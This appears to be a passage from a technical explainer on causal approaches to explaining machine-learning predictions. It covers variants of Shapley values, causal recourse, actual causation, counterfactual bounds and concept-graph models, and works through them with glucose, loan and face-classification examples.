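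Asymmetric values do better in this example. Breakfast comes before the reading, so they credit breakfast first, give it zero, and assign the whole difference of −13 to the reading. This makes sense, since after 100 grams a reading of 140 is nearer to the 125 expected without diabetes than to the 165 expected with it. But if the clinic had recorded hunger instead of breakfast, the asymmetric version would count both orders, because neither hunger nor the reading causes the other. One of those orders holds the reading fixed before crediting hunger, which would make hunger look like a sign of diabetes, whereas cc-Shapley would still give it zero.

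Martin and Haufe also tested the idea on 3,000 random linear SCMs. When a second variable acted mainly as a collider, observing it distorted the first variable's coefficient, but intervening on it did not. In the Sachs protein data, the protein PKC has a slight positive association with their target. cc-Shapley kept PKC's contribution positive, while ordinary Shapley values made it mixed or negative. The protein result is weaker evidence, since nobody knows the correct shares and the graph is disputed. The method also takes a lot of computation, because with 20 inputs, each input has more than half a million possible contexts, and each context requires fitting two models.

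### Crediting only the causes of an outcome

cc-Shapley still credits the glucose reading, although forcing the reading up gives nobody diabetes. This is deliberate. Martin and Haufe want to show which inputs carry information about the outcome, and for that purpose a symptom should count. But it means that a cc-Shapley value is not an intervention effect, and a doctor can't use it to choose a treatment.

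The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues describe changes in the prediction, so they do not measure effects on the outcome either. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) includes an example with a causal chain X → M → Y and a model that predicts M as 0.5·X + 0.5·Y. When X and Y are both 1, the prediction rises from an average of 0.5 to 1. The causal version gives X 0.375 of this rise and Y the other 0.125, although Y is an effect of M. The conditional version would give Y about 0.19.

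Do-Shapley values replace the prediction with the outcome itself:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

For diabetes, v is 15 per cent whichever inputs are set, so breakfast and the reading both get zero. Martin and Haufe see this as a reason to reject the approach, because it gives a useful test no importance. But zero is the right answer for someone asking what causes diabetes.

Do-Shapley values are more informative when the inputs are causes. Suppose the outcome is the reading of a patient with diabetes who ate the pancakes. The average reading is 115. Setting breakfast to 100 grams raises the expected reading to 131, setting diabetes to 1 raises it to 149, and setting both raises it to 165. Breakfast therefore gets 16 points of the 50-point increase and diabetes gets 34. If her actual reading was 150, the 15-point difference from the expected 165 is noise, and do-Shapley doesn't assign it to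 either input.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) shows how the versions differ with a salary example. Age affects education, both affect seniority, and all three affect salary. Suppose only an employee's degree has been revealed.

- The marginal version fills in age and seniority from the whole workforce, and so ignores any promotion that the degree brought.
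- The conditional version uses the ages of people with such a degree, as if granting a degree could change someone's age.
- Do-Shapley leaves age as it is in the workforce and lets seniority respond to the degree.

### Computing do-Shapley values

The number of interventions makes this difficult, because every set of inputs needs its own v(S) and 20 inputs have about a million sets. The original method, from 2022, derived a separate formula for each set and trained models to estimate its terms. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single SCM on the records, using a graph that someone supplies, and simulate every intervention in it. The trained SCM's equations may differ from the true ones, but it still gives the correct effect if the graph is right, the SCM reproduces the distribution of the data, and the effect is identifiable, meaning that the graph and that distribution determine it.

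Many of the interventions are also redundant. In the clinic where breakfast affects the glucose reading and the reading determines the insulin dose, setting both breakfast and the reading has the same effect on the dose as setting the reading alone. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) groups all sets that must have the same effect and evaluates each group once. In a long chain, there are about as many groups as inputs. In the worst case, where every input affects the outcome directly, no two sets can be grouped.

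The researchers examined 156 real datasets and found that the number of groups was often far below the maximum. Once their algorithm had evaluated every group, its values were exact up to rounding, while methods that sampled sets without using the graph still had errors after twice as many evaluations. These tests measured only how well the algorithm calculated the values. The researchers had no true graphs for the datasets, so they learned an SCM from each one and treated it as correct.

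Witter and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are identifiable from the graph and the data if and only if the effect of setting each input by itself is identifiable. An analyst with 20 inputs therefore needs at most 20 checks, rather than one for every set of inputs, and can make them before training any model. Inputs that do not affect the outcome get a value of zero and need no check.

If ambition affects both education and salary but nobody recorded it, a check might show that the effect of education is not identifiable. More computing would not help then; the analyst would need an instrumental variable or an assumption about the form of the equations. Even if every check succeeds, the result holds only for the graph the analyst drew.

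### Attribution with an uncertain graph

A rough graph is enough for Heskes and colleagues' method, which accepts groups of inputs in causal order, without arrows inside each group. In the slides *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur orders the inputs for real bicycle rental data with the long-term trend first, the time of year second, and temperature, wind and humidity last. The user must also say whether the inputs within a group affect one another or share a hidden cause, because this changes how much of the prediction each input is credited with.

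When nobody can supply even an order, an algorithm can learn the graph from the records, but usually only up to Markov equivalence. *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* (Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2026) computes causal Shapley values for every graph that the algorithm cannot rule out and reports them all. In the two-input example, the data might leave both directions open, so the list would contain (0.8, 2.2) and (0, 3). Unlike a single pair of numbers, this list would show a user that X2 gets at least 2.2 and that the share of X1 depends on the unresolved causal direction.

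The true graph may be missing from the list, since discovery algorithms make many errors. Roos and colleagues found that even then, in most of the settings they tested, their values were closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional values were. So a partly wrong graph can be better than none if the aim is to approximate causal Shapley values. But because these are averages, a doctor explaining one patient's prediction can't tell whether that prediction is an exception. Bucur mentions a study of covid-19 and social conditions in the United States that used three plausible graphs drawn up in advance. Experts who disagree about a few arrows could also draw up several graphs.

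### Credit in one particular case

Do-Shapley values average over everyone who might have had the same inputs, including people for whom the inputs worked differently. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, narrow this group using what happened in the case being explained. Their counterfactual Shapley values are calculated as follows.

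1. Consider only the values of the noise that fit what was observed, including the outcome.
2. Choose a set of inputs and replace their values with those of a randomly drawn other case, keeping this case's noise.
3. Work out what the outcome would then have been, and subtract it from the actual outcome.
4. Average over many replacements, and divide the differences among the inputs with the Shapley formula.

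Drawing the replacements at random gives unusual causes more credit. A forest fire started by lightning also needs oxygen, but almost every alternative case would have oxygen too, so replacing it rarely changes anything and the lightning gets the credit. Lee and colleagues also prove that an input gets zero credit if, given what was observed, changing it could not have changed the outcome.

They tested this on two networks that detect open mouths in photographs of celebrities. A smile often opens the mouth, so a network can use smiling as a shortcut. For one network, the researchers reweighted the training photographs so that smiling and open mouths were unrelated. They then chose a photograph of an actor smiling with his mouth closed. His smile had evidently not opened his mouth, so they expected its share of the reweighted network's prediction to be zero. The conditional and interventional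 Shapley values for the smile were both positive, while the counterfactual share was indistinguishable from zero. For the ordinary network, all three were positive.

The researchers used 20 photographs for each combination of smile and mouth. Where they expected the two networks to differ, the signs of the counterfactual values distinguished them, and the signs of the other values generally did not. This supports the method, but the researchers inferred the expected answers from how the networks were trained, and nobody confirmed that the reweighted network had stopped using smiles.

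In another test, networks classified coloured handwritten digits. The zeros were white, so changing their hue had no effect. For a network that used colour, the interventional version still attributed part of the prediction to hue when the digit was a zero. The counterfactual version gave a range for hue's contribution that included 0, which is compatible with no effect but doesn't establish it.

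A range was the best available answer because data rarely identify counterfactuals. Even a perfect experiment shows only how outcomes are distributed under each setting, not which outcomes the same case would have under different settings. Gao and Zhao face the same problem with a related measure, used to explain how an outcome varies across a population. They obtain a single answer by assuming, roughly, that cases which rank high under one setting also rank high under every other. The additive noise in the glucose equation guarantees that this assumption holds. It could easily be false in a drug trial, where a treatment may help some patients and harm others.

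### Choosing a version

In the table, each misreading treats the answer to one question as the answer to another.

| Question | Version | Knowledge it needs | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model use this input? | Marginal | The model and a sample of typical inputs | Changing the patient would change the prediction in the same way |
| How much does learning this value change the expected prediction? | Conditional | The model and how its inputs vary together | The model uses every input that gets credit |
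| How would the prediction change if someone changed this input in the world? | Causal | The model, the causal order of the inputs and any hidden common causes | The outcome would change too |
| How much of the prediction goes back to the earliest causes? | Asymmetric | The model and the causal order of the inputs | Inputs later in the order have little effect |
| Which inputs carry information about the outcome, without collider bias? | cc-Shapley | A causal graph that includes the outcome, and data to estimate its equations | The shares add up to the prediction, or measure effects |
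| Which inputs affect the outcome? | Do-Shapley | A causal graph in which each input's own effect is identifiable | An input with no credit is useless for prediction |
| Which inputs made a difference in this case? | Counterfactual | An SCM, or assumptions strong enough to give a narrow range | The same change would help the next patient |

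## Explaining a single case with counterfactuals

When a bank turns down an applicant, she usually wants to know what would have changed its decision about her. This is a counterfactual question. Assigning each feature a share of the prediction does not answer it, but a structural causal model (SCM) can, in three steps.

### Three steps for one patient

A patient without diabetes ate 60 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast and has a glucose reading of 133. We can work out what the reading would have been without breakfast in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

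1. Infer the noise. Since 133 = 85 + 0.4·60 + 40·0 + U, her noise U is 24.
2. Change the variable. Replace the equation for breakfast with C = 0.
3. Recompute. With the same noise, G = 85 + 0 + 0 + 24 = 109.

The first step does not always give a single value for the noise. If nobody knew whether she had diabetes, her noise could be 24 without it or −16 with it, and Bayes' rule would give a 47 per cent probability that she has it. Skipping breakfast would lead to a reading of 109 either way. But if she had not had diabetes, her reading would have been 133 with a probability of 53 per cent or 93 with a probability of 47 per cent. The counterfactual Shapley values described earlier start from the same inference about the noise.

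### The nearest counterfactual

Many tools that offer "counterfactual explanations" skip these steps. They search for the input x′ closest to the person's actual input x that gets a different decision from the predictor h:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

The search needs no causal graph, and its answer correctly describes the predictor, but that answer can fail badly as advice. Suppose a clinic flags anyone whose predicted probability of diabetes is at least 50 per cent. The patient with a reading of 125 and no breakfast has a prediction of 99.8 per cent. If the search may change only breakfast, because she cannot directly choose her reading, it finds that about 40 grams of carbohydrate would lower the prediction to 47 per cent. But, as shown earlier, actually eating that much would also raise her reading and leave the prediction at 99.8 per cent.

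Advice of this kind can also cost too much. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The predictor approves a loan when

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

Her score is $200,000. If only one input changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. In the first option, she gets a $25,000 rise and saves none of it.

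Another drawback is that counterfactual explanations often include unnecessary changes, as You, Bian and Cao (2026) point out in *Refining Counterfactual Explanations With Joint-Distribution-Informed Shapley Towards Actionable Minimality*.

### Causal recourse

Karimi and his co-authors replace the search over inputs with a search over actions:

minimise cost(A) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

Here x_A is the set of inputs the person would have after taking action A, calculated using the three steps. In the loan example, people save 30 per cent of their salary, so balance = 0.3 × salary + U.

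The applicant's noise is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to her score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through her savings, so she needs a rise of 25,000/2.5 = $10,000. Her savings would then be $28,000 and her score exactly $225,000. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each change by the range of that input. On this scale, adding $5,000 to her savings takes about twice as much effort as getting the $10,000 rise.

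It has been proved that acting on a nearest counterfactual generally produces the intended inputs only if the inputs a person changes do not affect any others. With a correct structural causal model and the same available actions, the best causal advice never requires more effort than advice taken from a nearest counterfactual.

They also tried the method on German credit data. A predictor rated a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months as a risk. In his nearest counterfactual, he was six years older. The advice from causal recourse was to wait a year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months and take 42 per cent less effort overall. For 50 rejected people, following advice from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than causal recourse when the predictor was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it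 was a decision tree. However, the researchers estimated the SCM by linear regression and judged the advice with the same SCM, and no applicant tried the advice.

Some actions add to a variable without disconnecting it from its causes. Someone who borrows from her family can keep saving, and an insulin injection does not switch off the body's own regulation. For these actions, step two adds an amount to the variable's equation instead of replacing the equation. Other inputs, such as a credit score, can change only through their causes, so the search may let them change but should not recommend changing them directly.

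These counterfactual explanations all need a structural causal model (SCM). The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that analysts who learn an SCM from data may have to assume there are no hidden confounders, which can be unrealistic. It describes an alternative that bounds the expected effect of an action.

### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

Causal recourse finds an action that would flip the prediction, but the action may not help the person. An insulin injection that lowered the fasting patient's reading from 125 to 109 would reduce her predicted probability of diabetes to 47 per cent. The clinic would no longer flag her, even though she would be just as likely to have diabetes as before.

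The loan applicant could borrow $5,000 from her family and pass the bank's test, but she would have another debt to repay. A pay rise would more plausibly help her repay the loan. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to add repayment to the SCM and require that the action make it more likely. If the bank recommends actions that change only the prediction, its predictor will also become less accurate for the people who follow the advice.

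### When either cause would have been enough

Other counterfactual questions are about the cause of an outcome that has already happened. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a reading is above 120. A patient with diabetes eats 100 grams of carbohydrate, her noise term is zero, and her reading is 165.

Under the "but for" test, something caused the alarm if the alarm would not have sounded without it. Her reading would have been 125 if she had skipped breakfast, and the same if she had not had diabetes. The alarm would have sounded in both cases, so neither breakfast nor diabetes counts as a cause under this test.

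Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of variables is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The variables had the values in question, and the outcome happened.
2. Changing those values would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. The variables held fixed are called witnesses.
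3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Neither breakfast nor diabetes alone meets the second condition. Changing both lowers the reading to 85, so the two together are the actual cause.

Witnesses matter more when one cause stops another from operating. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a hypothetical bank that checks the credit of men only and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have rejected her without checking it. The "but for" test therefore again finds no cause.

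In the structural causal model (SCM) for this bank, a man gets a loan unless he has failed a credit check. Alice was refused a loan, but she has not failed a check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause of the refusal. Her credit is not an actual cause, whichever variables we hold fixed as witnesses. Most people would agree, since the bank never looked at her credit.

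But the verdict depends on a detail of the SCM. Suppose a man gets a loan only if he has passed a check. The bank's decisions about all applicants stay the same. Alice has not passed a check, and if we hold that fixed, she is rejected whatever her gender. If we hold nothing fixed as a witness, changing her gender leads to a check, which she fails, so she is still rejected. Her gender now counts as a cause only together with her credit. An auditor therefore needs to know the steps by which the bank decides, as well as its decisions.

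### Actual causes of a neural network's prediction

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies Halpern's definition of actual cause to neural networks whose inputs affect one another. Its algorithm takes a network and an SCM of yes-or-no inputs and finds every actual cause of a prediction, along with the fewest witnesses each cause needs.

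Finding a cause is difficult because each of the n inputs can be part of the candidate cause, a witness, or free to follow its equation, which gives up to 3ⁿ combinations. The algorithm takes one candidate cause at a time, starting with the smallest, and at first leaves the roles of all other inputs open. It then calculates the highest and lowest outputs the network could give. It rejects the candidate if every possible output leaves the decision unchanged, and accepts it as a cause if every possible output changes the decision. Otherwise, it chooses another input and repeats the calculation for each role that input could have.

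One example is a loan applicant with a low income, high expenses, no negative cash flow, unsecured debt and a guarantor. The network rates her as high-risk. The algorithm finds two causes. One is her low income, and the other is the combination of her expenses and unsecured debt. If the algorithm treats the inputs as unconnected, it misses that her income alone is enough to cause the rating, because a change in income flips the rating only by changing her expenses.

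On randomly generated SCMs, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 inputs within a three-minute limit. Checking every combination exceeded that limit from 22 inputs onward. At 20 inputs, the median times were 5.8 seconds for the algorithm and 92 seconds for the full check, and wherever both finished, they found the same causes. More than two-thirds of completed runs found several causes, so a tool that reports only one will often leave out equally valid ones.

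Strobel and colleagues also examined a network that flags American households whose food-assistance benefits may contain an error. It has 20 inputs, ten of which follow from the other ten under federal rules. The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. The algorithm found a median of 23 causes per profile, compared with 50 when it ignored the rules. Of the causes it found without the rules, 14.9 per cent were spurious, meaning the change no longer removed the flag once the dependent inputs were recalculated.

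A caseworker could hardly use 23 causes for one household. Some may also involve impossible changes, because the SCM treats "assets of at most $2,750" and "assets of at most $4,250" as unconnected, which allows a household to meet the lower limit but not the higher one. The causes explain why the network flagged a household, but the network predicts errors only slightly better than chance, with a ranking score of 0.62, so they are weak evidence about why a benefit was wrong.

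### Grading causes by necessity and sufficiency

Halpern's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but Pearl also proposed scores between 0 and 1. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither happened. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the outcome would happen with the cause and not without it.

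These scores can miss the cause that actually led to a decision. Suppose Alice's bank checks the credit of 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and still rejects anyone it does not check. Men who fail the check get a loan 5 per cent of the time, and women who pass it get one 90 per cent of the time. For someone with Alice's bad credit, the PNS of gender is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. For a woman, the PNS of credit is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Credit therefore scores four times as high as gender, although the bank probably never checked Alice's credit.

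*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* adds witnesses to this calculation. Its method, probabilistic causal impact, repeatedly draws values for the noise, a set of suspected causes and a set of witnesses. It runs the model twice with the same noise and witnesses, first with the suspected causes at their actual values and then with different ones. A variable's score is the share of all draws in which it is a suspected cause and the outcome stays the same in the first run but changes in the second. Gender scores 0.263 and credit 0.199. Without witnesses, credit would still score higher, at 0.240 to gender's 0.210.

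Those figures allow for the possibility that the bank did check Alice. If it is known that the bank did not, the same calculation gives about 0.30 for gender and 0.19 for credit. All of credit's score then comes from draws that change credit and gender together, so changing one variable at a time would give credit a score of zero. A score therefore means little unless the analyst also reports which sets of variables the method could draw.

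The method can handle larger problems because it samples combinations instead of checking them all. On a test problem with known causes, an exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables. With an hour allowed for each size, sampling reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings. It identified the right cause at least 85 per cent of the time on problems with up to about 60 variables, according to one passage of the paper, or up to 89, according to another.

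The method also works for quantities that vary continuously. In a simulated epidemic with a lockdown and a mask policy, the "but for" test could not separate their contributions to crossing a set threshold. The new method gave the lockdown about twice as much responsibility as the mask policy, and ranked it first in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics. The method also ran on a commercial house-valuation model trained on millions of data points, but nobody knows the right answer in that case, so the test shows only that the calculation is feasible. The method needs a model that can simulate counterfactuals, and it takes that model's equations as given.

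### Two SCMs that differ only on single cases

Even perfect experiments don't always determine a counterfactual. Suppose the noise switches sign when people fast, so that a fasting patient's reading is 85 + 40·Y − U. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, every experiment on breakfast gives the same distribution of readings as before. But without breakfast, the patient with a reading of 133 would have had a reading of 85 − 24 = 61 instead of 109. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) gives a pair of equations that differ in the same way, Y = sgn(X)·U and Y = U, where sgn(X) is the sign of X.

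The loan applicant's low income has the same problem. In the SCM that Strobel and colleagues use, a high income leads to high expenses and a low income to low expenses, but noise reverses this rule for some people. This applicant has high expenses and a low income, so we infer in the first step that the rule is reversed for her and that a high income would give her low expenses.

Now suppose the rule is reversed for 10 per cent of people. A different SCM could have 10 per cent who spend heavily whatever they earn, 10 per cent who never do, and 80 per cent who follow the rule. In both SCMs, assigning people high incomes gives 90 per cent of them high expenses, and assigning them low incomes gives 10 per cent of them high expenses. But in the second SCM, this applicant is one of the heavy spenders, so she would have high expenses even on a high income. The network would still rate her as high-risk,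 so her low income would not be a cause of that rating.

*Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes this ambiguity for any yes-or-no cause and effect. An effect can copy its cause, reverse it, always happen or never happen, and experiments do not determine how common each of these patterns is. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a general proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all SCMs, data from a lower level of Pearl's ladder cannot answer some questions at higher levels.

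Karimi is right that the true SCM would determine the answer to every counterfactual, but no experiment can identify it in cases like these. Some researchers restrict the model's equations so that each counterfactual has only one answer, as in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023). How far the answer can be trusted depends on how realistic those restrictions are.

### Reporting a range

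A careful report includes the range of answers the evidence allows and the assumption that would narrow it. For example, among the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 in 100 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 in 100 survive without it. A treated patient who survived asks whether the treatment saved her life.

Of the 40 who survive with radiotherapy, at most 20 would have survived without it, so the probability that she needed it is at least 50 per cent. It could be as high as 100 per cent if radiotherapy would kill all 20 of the people who would survive untreated. If her doctors can rule out that radiotherapy kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, the probability is exactly 50 per cent.

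With more variables, an analyst can find such bounds by computer. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) proves that, when every variable has finitely many values, SCMs with finitely many noise values can reproduce every possible counterfactual distribution. The analyst can therefore search over the probabilities of those noise values for the lowest and highest answers that fit the data.

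For a glucose reading, the range depends on how closely a patient's noise after breakfast matches the noise she would have had while fasting. Call the correlation between them ρ, and suppose both are normally distributed. The expected fasting reading of the patient who measured 133 is then

85 + 24·ρ

The estimate is 109 if the noise would have been the same (ρ = 1), 85 if the two noise terms are unrelated (ρ = 0), and 61 if the noise would have had the opposite sign (ρ = −1). If her readings have run high on other mornings, both before and after meals, her doctor has some reason to choose a ρ near 1. Otherwise the doctor should report the whole range from 61 to 109.

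## Building causal structure into the model

When the evidence does not determine the answer to a counterfactual question, a doctor can report a range of answers. A designer can instead build the predictor so that the question has only one answer. For images, this usually starts with having the predictor use concepts instead of raw pixels. Concepts are properties that people can name, such as "smiling" or "tumour present". In the sciences, the designer can write a known law into the model or have a computer search for a new one.

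### Equally accurate models that disagree

*From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) calls a class of models causally interpretable for a question if all models in the class that fit the same data imply the same answer. The class is a design choice, such as all predictors that use three particular concepts. Two models fit the same data if every combination of image, concepts and prediction occurs equally often in both.

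Suppose a predictor labels a face attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, and someone in a photograph has both. Without the smile, the label would be the same only if the cheekbones still looked high, and they might not, because smiling lifts the cheeks. In the data, the probability of high cheekbones is 0.3 without a smile and 0.6 with one. At least two mechanisms could produce these figures.

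- One source of noise determines whether a person's cheekbones look high when she smiles, and an independent source determines whether they look high when she doesn't. The photograph gives information only about the first, so the probability that her cheekbones would have stayed high is 0.3.
- Smiling can add high cheekbones but never remove them. Out of 100 people, 60 have high cheekbones when they smile, and 30 of those 60 have them anyway. The probability is 30/60 = 0.5.

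(Hwang and colleagues print 0.2 for the first mechanism, but their stated probabilities give 0.3.)

Both mechanisms generate the same photographs and labels, so collecting more photographs would not distinguish between them. Other mechanisms that fit the data give probabilities anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Predictors that use both concepts are therefore not causally interpretable for questions about smiling. Hwang and colleagues also prove that predictors working directly from pixels are not causally interpretable for questions about changing any concept.

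These results are about what would have happened to the face. An auditor who only edits the predictor's entries still gets a definite answer, as she did with the breakfast entry. If she changes "smiling" to "no" but leaves "high cheekbones" at "yes", the label stays the same.

### Choosing which concepts to use

Hwang and colleagues give an exact criterion. A predictor is causally interpretable for a question about changing a concept if and only if it uses nothing except that concept and its non-descendants, which are the concepts it does not affect. For questions about smiling, a predictor may use smiling and gender but not cheekbones. The answer then has a closed formula:

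P(prediction if W were w′ | x) = Σₜ P(prediction | w′, t) × P(t | x)

Here x is the photograph, W is the concept being changed, and t runs over the values of the other concepts that the predictor uses. In practice, a network detects those other concepts in the photograph, someone enters the new value of W, and the classifier makes its prediction. The calculation is simple because changing W does not change the other concepts.

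A designer who wants to answer several questions can use only the concepts that the criterion allows for all of them. There is always a single largest set of such concepts, and finding it requires knowing what each concept in the questions affects, but not the rest of the causal graph. Mistakes are hard to notice because the formula still produces a number. For example, if the designer overlooks that smiling also opens the mouth, that number may be wrong.

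The criterion also implies a trade-off with accuracy. Requiring a predictor to be interpretable for more questions can shrink the set of concepts it may use but never enlarge it. Likewise, adding a concept never makes the predictor interpretable for more questions. The loss of accuracy depends on how informative the excluded concepts are.

In the glucose example, the criterion removes all the model's predictive power. If the question is what the prediction would have been had the patient eaten something else, the criterion excludes the glucose reading, because breakfast affects it. The predictor can then use only breakfast, which is unrelated to diabetes, so it gives every patient a probability of 15 per cent. But the criterion is for designers who know the graph and not the equations. A designer willing to assume the glucose equation, including its additive noise, can keep the reading and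 calculate that the fasting patient's prediction would have stayed at 99.8 per cent.

Hwang and colleagues tested the criterion on BarMNIST, 60,000 images of handwritten digits that they coloured and sometimes marked with a bar at the top. Whether the digit was low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9) affected the chance of a bar. Colour was correlated with the digit but affected neither the digit nor the bar. They trained four predictors of a label that depended on all three concepts. Because they had written the equations themselves, they knew the correct answer to every counterfactual question.

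The predictor that used all three concepts was the most accurate, but the estimates of what it would have predicted for a different digit had large errors. These estimates were correct for the two predictors that ignored the bar. For questions about colour, the estimates were correct for all four predictors. The rule that generated the labels limits accuracy to 90 per cent with all three concepts and to about 85 per cent without the bar, so making the predictor interpretable by ignoring the bar lowered the maximum accuracy by a fairly small amount, about 5 percentage points.

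Hwang and colleagues also trained predictors of attractiveness on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. A predictor that used only smiling and gender consistently gave higher scores when the researchers changed "smiling" to "yes". Predictors that also used cheekbones or an open mouth often did not. The researchers note that the first result agrees with common sense. This is weak support, because nobody knows the correct answers for real faces, and a faithful explanation should also show when a predictor has learned something that contradicts common sense.

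### Concepts arranged in a graph

The standard way to use concepts is a concept bottleneck model, in which one network detects the concepts in an image and another predicts the label from them alone. A doctor can correct a wrongly detected concept and see how the prediction changes. But these models treat the concepts as unconnected direct causes of the label, so changing "smoker" to "no" doesn't change the concepts for smoking-related illnesses.

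*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) lets the network learn a graph that connects the concepts and includes the label as another variable.

1. An encoder turns the image into two lists of numbers for each variable, one representing its presence and the other its absence.
2. The network makes a first estimate of each variable and mixes the two lists accordingly. If it estimates a 70 per cent chance of a smile, the mixture is 70 per cent "smile" and 30 per cent "no smile".
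3. It estimates each variable again, this time from the mixtures for the variables with arrows into it, together with its own two lists.
4. Training adjusts the strength of every arrow along with the rest of the network. It drops weak arrows and penalises cycles.
5. After training, the network follows the graph. It estimates the variables that have no causes from the image, then their effects, and so on until it reaches the label.

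The penalty for cycles is

Tr[(I + (β/n)·A²)ⁿ] − n

where A² is the table of squared arrow strengths, n is the number of variables, I is the identity matrix and β is a positive constant. Raising the matrix to a power adds up the strengths of all routes from one variable to another. The trace, Tr, picks out the routes that end where they began, so the penalty is zero only if the graph has no cycles.

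On three image datasets and a synthetic one with only four variables, the method was between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network of similar capacity. On CelebA, for example, it scored 78.2 per cent and the ordinary network 79.6. But correcting one concept can improve the predictions for others. After seven corrections on CelebA, accuracy on the uncorrected variables rose by about 15 points, whereas bottleneck models needed corrections to every concept for a similar gain. Dominici and colleagues report a gain of up to 25 points for concepts alone, but the scale of their chart stops at 10. All these gains assume that the corrections are right.

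As Dominici and colleagues stress, the learned graph describes the network's reasoning and may be wrong about the world. A network might predict heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking, even though smoking causes lung cancer and not the reverse. On CelebA, their network inferred "wearing lipstick" from "attractive", which is a plausible way to guess who is wearing lipstick but doesn't plausibly explain why they wear it.

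The graph may also change when the network is retrained. In another of their CelebA examples, changing "wearing lipstick" to "yes" also changed "attractive" to "yes". An effect cannot change its cause in a graph without cycles, so the two examples presumably come from networks that learned different graphs. Each graph could be a faithful explanation of its own network, but a user should not expect a retrained network to make predictions in the same way.

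Hwang and colleagues object that methods like this one often do not guarantee that equally good models give the same counterfactual answers. The objection is fair if we want to know how a person's face would have changed. It matters less to an engineer checking a particular network, because she can set a variable in that network and run it.

### Concepts that carry extra information

Dominici and colleagues propose a test called blocking for engineers who want to make sure that a variable, such as gender, cannot influence a prediction. The engineer holds fixed every variable that gender points to in the causal graph, then switches gender and checks whether the prediction changes. In their experiments on pairs of connected variables, blocking reduced the effect to exactly zero in causal concept graph models, but about 98 to 100 per cent of it remained in bottleneck models.

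The zero follows from the design, since a change to gender has no route left through the graph. But gender can also reach the prediction outside the graph. The encoder computes the lists of numbers for every variable from the whole photograph, so the lists for "wearing lipstick" may contain traces of gender. Switching the gender variable does not alter the photograph or those lists, so the test would give zero even if the network were still picking up gender from the pixels.

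Researchers call this problem leakage. A concept leaks when its representation, even a single score, carries information that its name does not cover. Suppose a network processes a patient's notes and passes only one concept, "high glucose reading", to a second network as a score between 0 and 1. If its designers train it to predict diabetes, it may learn to give a high reading a score of 0.9 after toast and 0.6 after pancakes. Both scores round to "high", but the second network can use the difference to infer what the patient ate. A doctor who sees "high reading, so probably diabetes" has an incomplete explanation. If she corrects the score to 1, she also erases the information about the meal and may make the prediction worse.

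A simple check is to replace the scores with the true yes-or-no values and measure accuracy again. If accuracy falls, the scores probably contained extra information. Dominici and colleagues use the true values at one stage of training partly to reduce leakage, but their lists of numbers can still leak information. Hwang and colleagues' predictors are also at risk because the network that detects concepts was trained together with the one that predicts the label. A score for "smiling" could therefore reintroduce the information about cheekbones that their criterion had excluded.

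### Adding causal structure around an existing classifier

A hospital or company may be unable to rebuild a classifier it already uses. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the classifier unchanged and adds an SCM of the concepts and an image generator that redraws a photograph to match a given list of concepts.

They score a change by its probability of sufficiency, which here is the chance that changing a concept would flip the classifier's output, given the photograph and the current output. The SCM supplies the probabilities of any further changes, the generator produces an image of each possible result, and the classifier labels the images. The score is the total probability of the images whose label has flipped.

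In one example, a classifier labels a woman in a CelebA photograph as young. The SCM implies that she would be more likely to have grey hair or glasses if she were old, so the generator draws an older face with each combination of the two. The classifier labels the face old if it has grey hair, glasses or both, but young if it has neither. The three faces labelled old have a combined probability of 0.12, so the classifier would probably still have called her young. If the researchers had treated the concepts as unconnected, her hair and glasses would have stayed the same and the score would have been zero.

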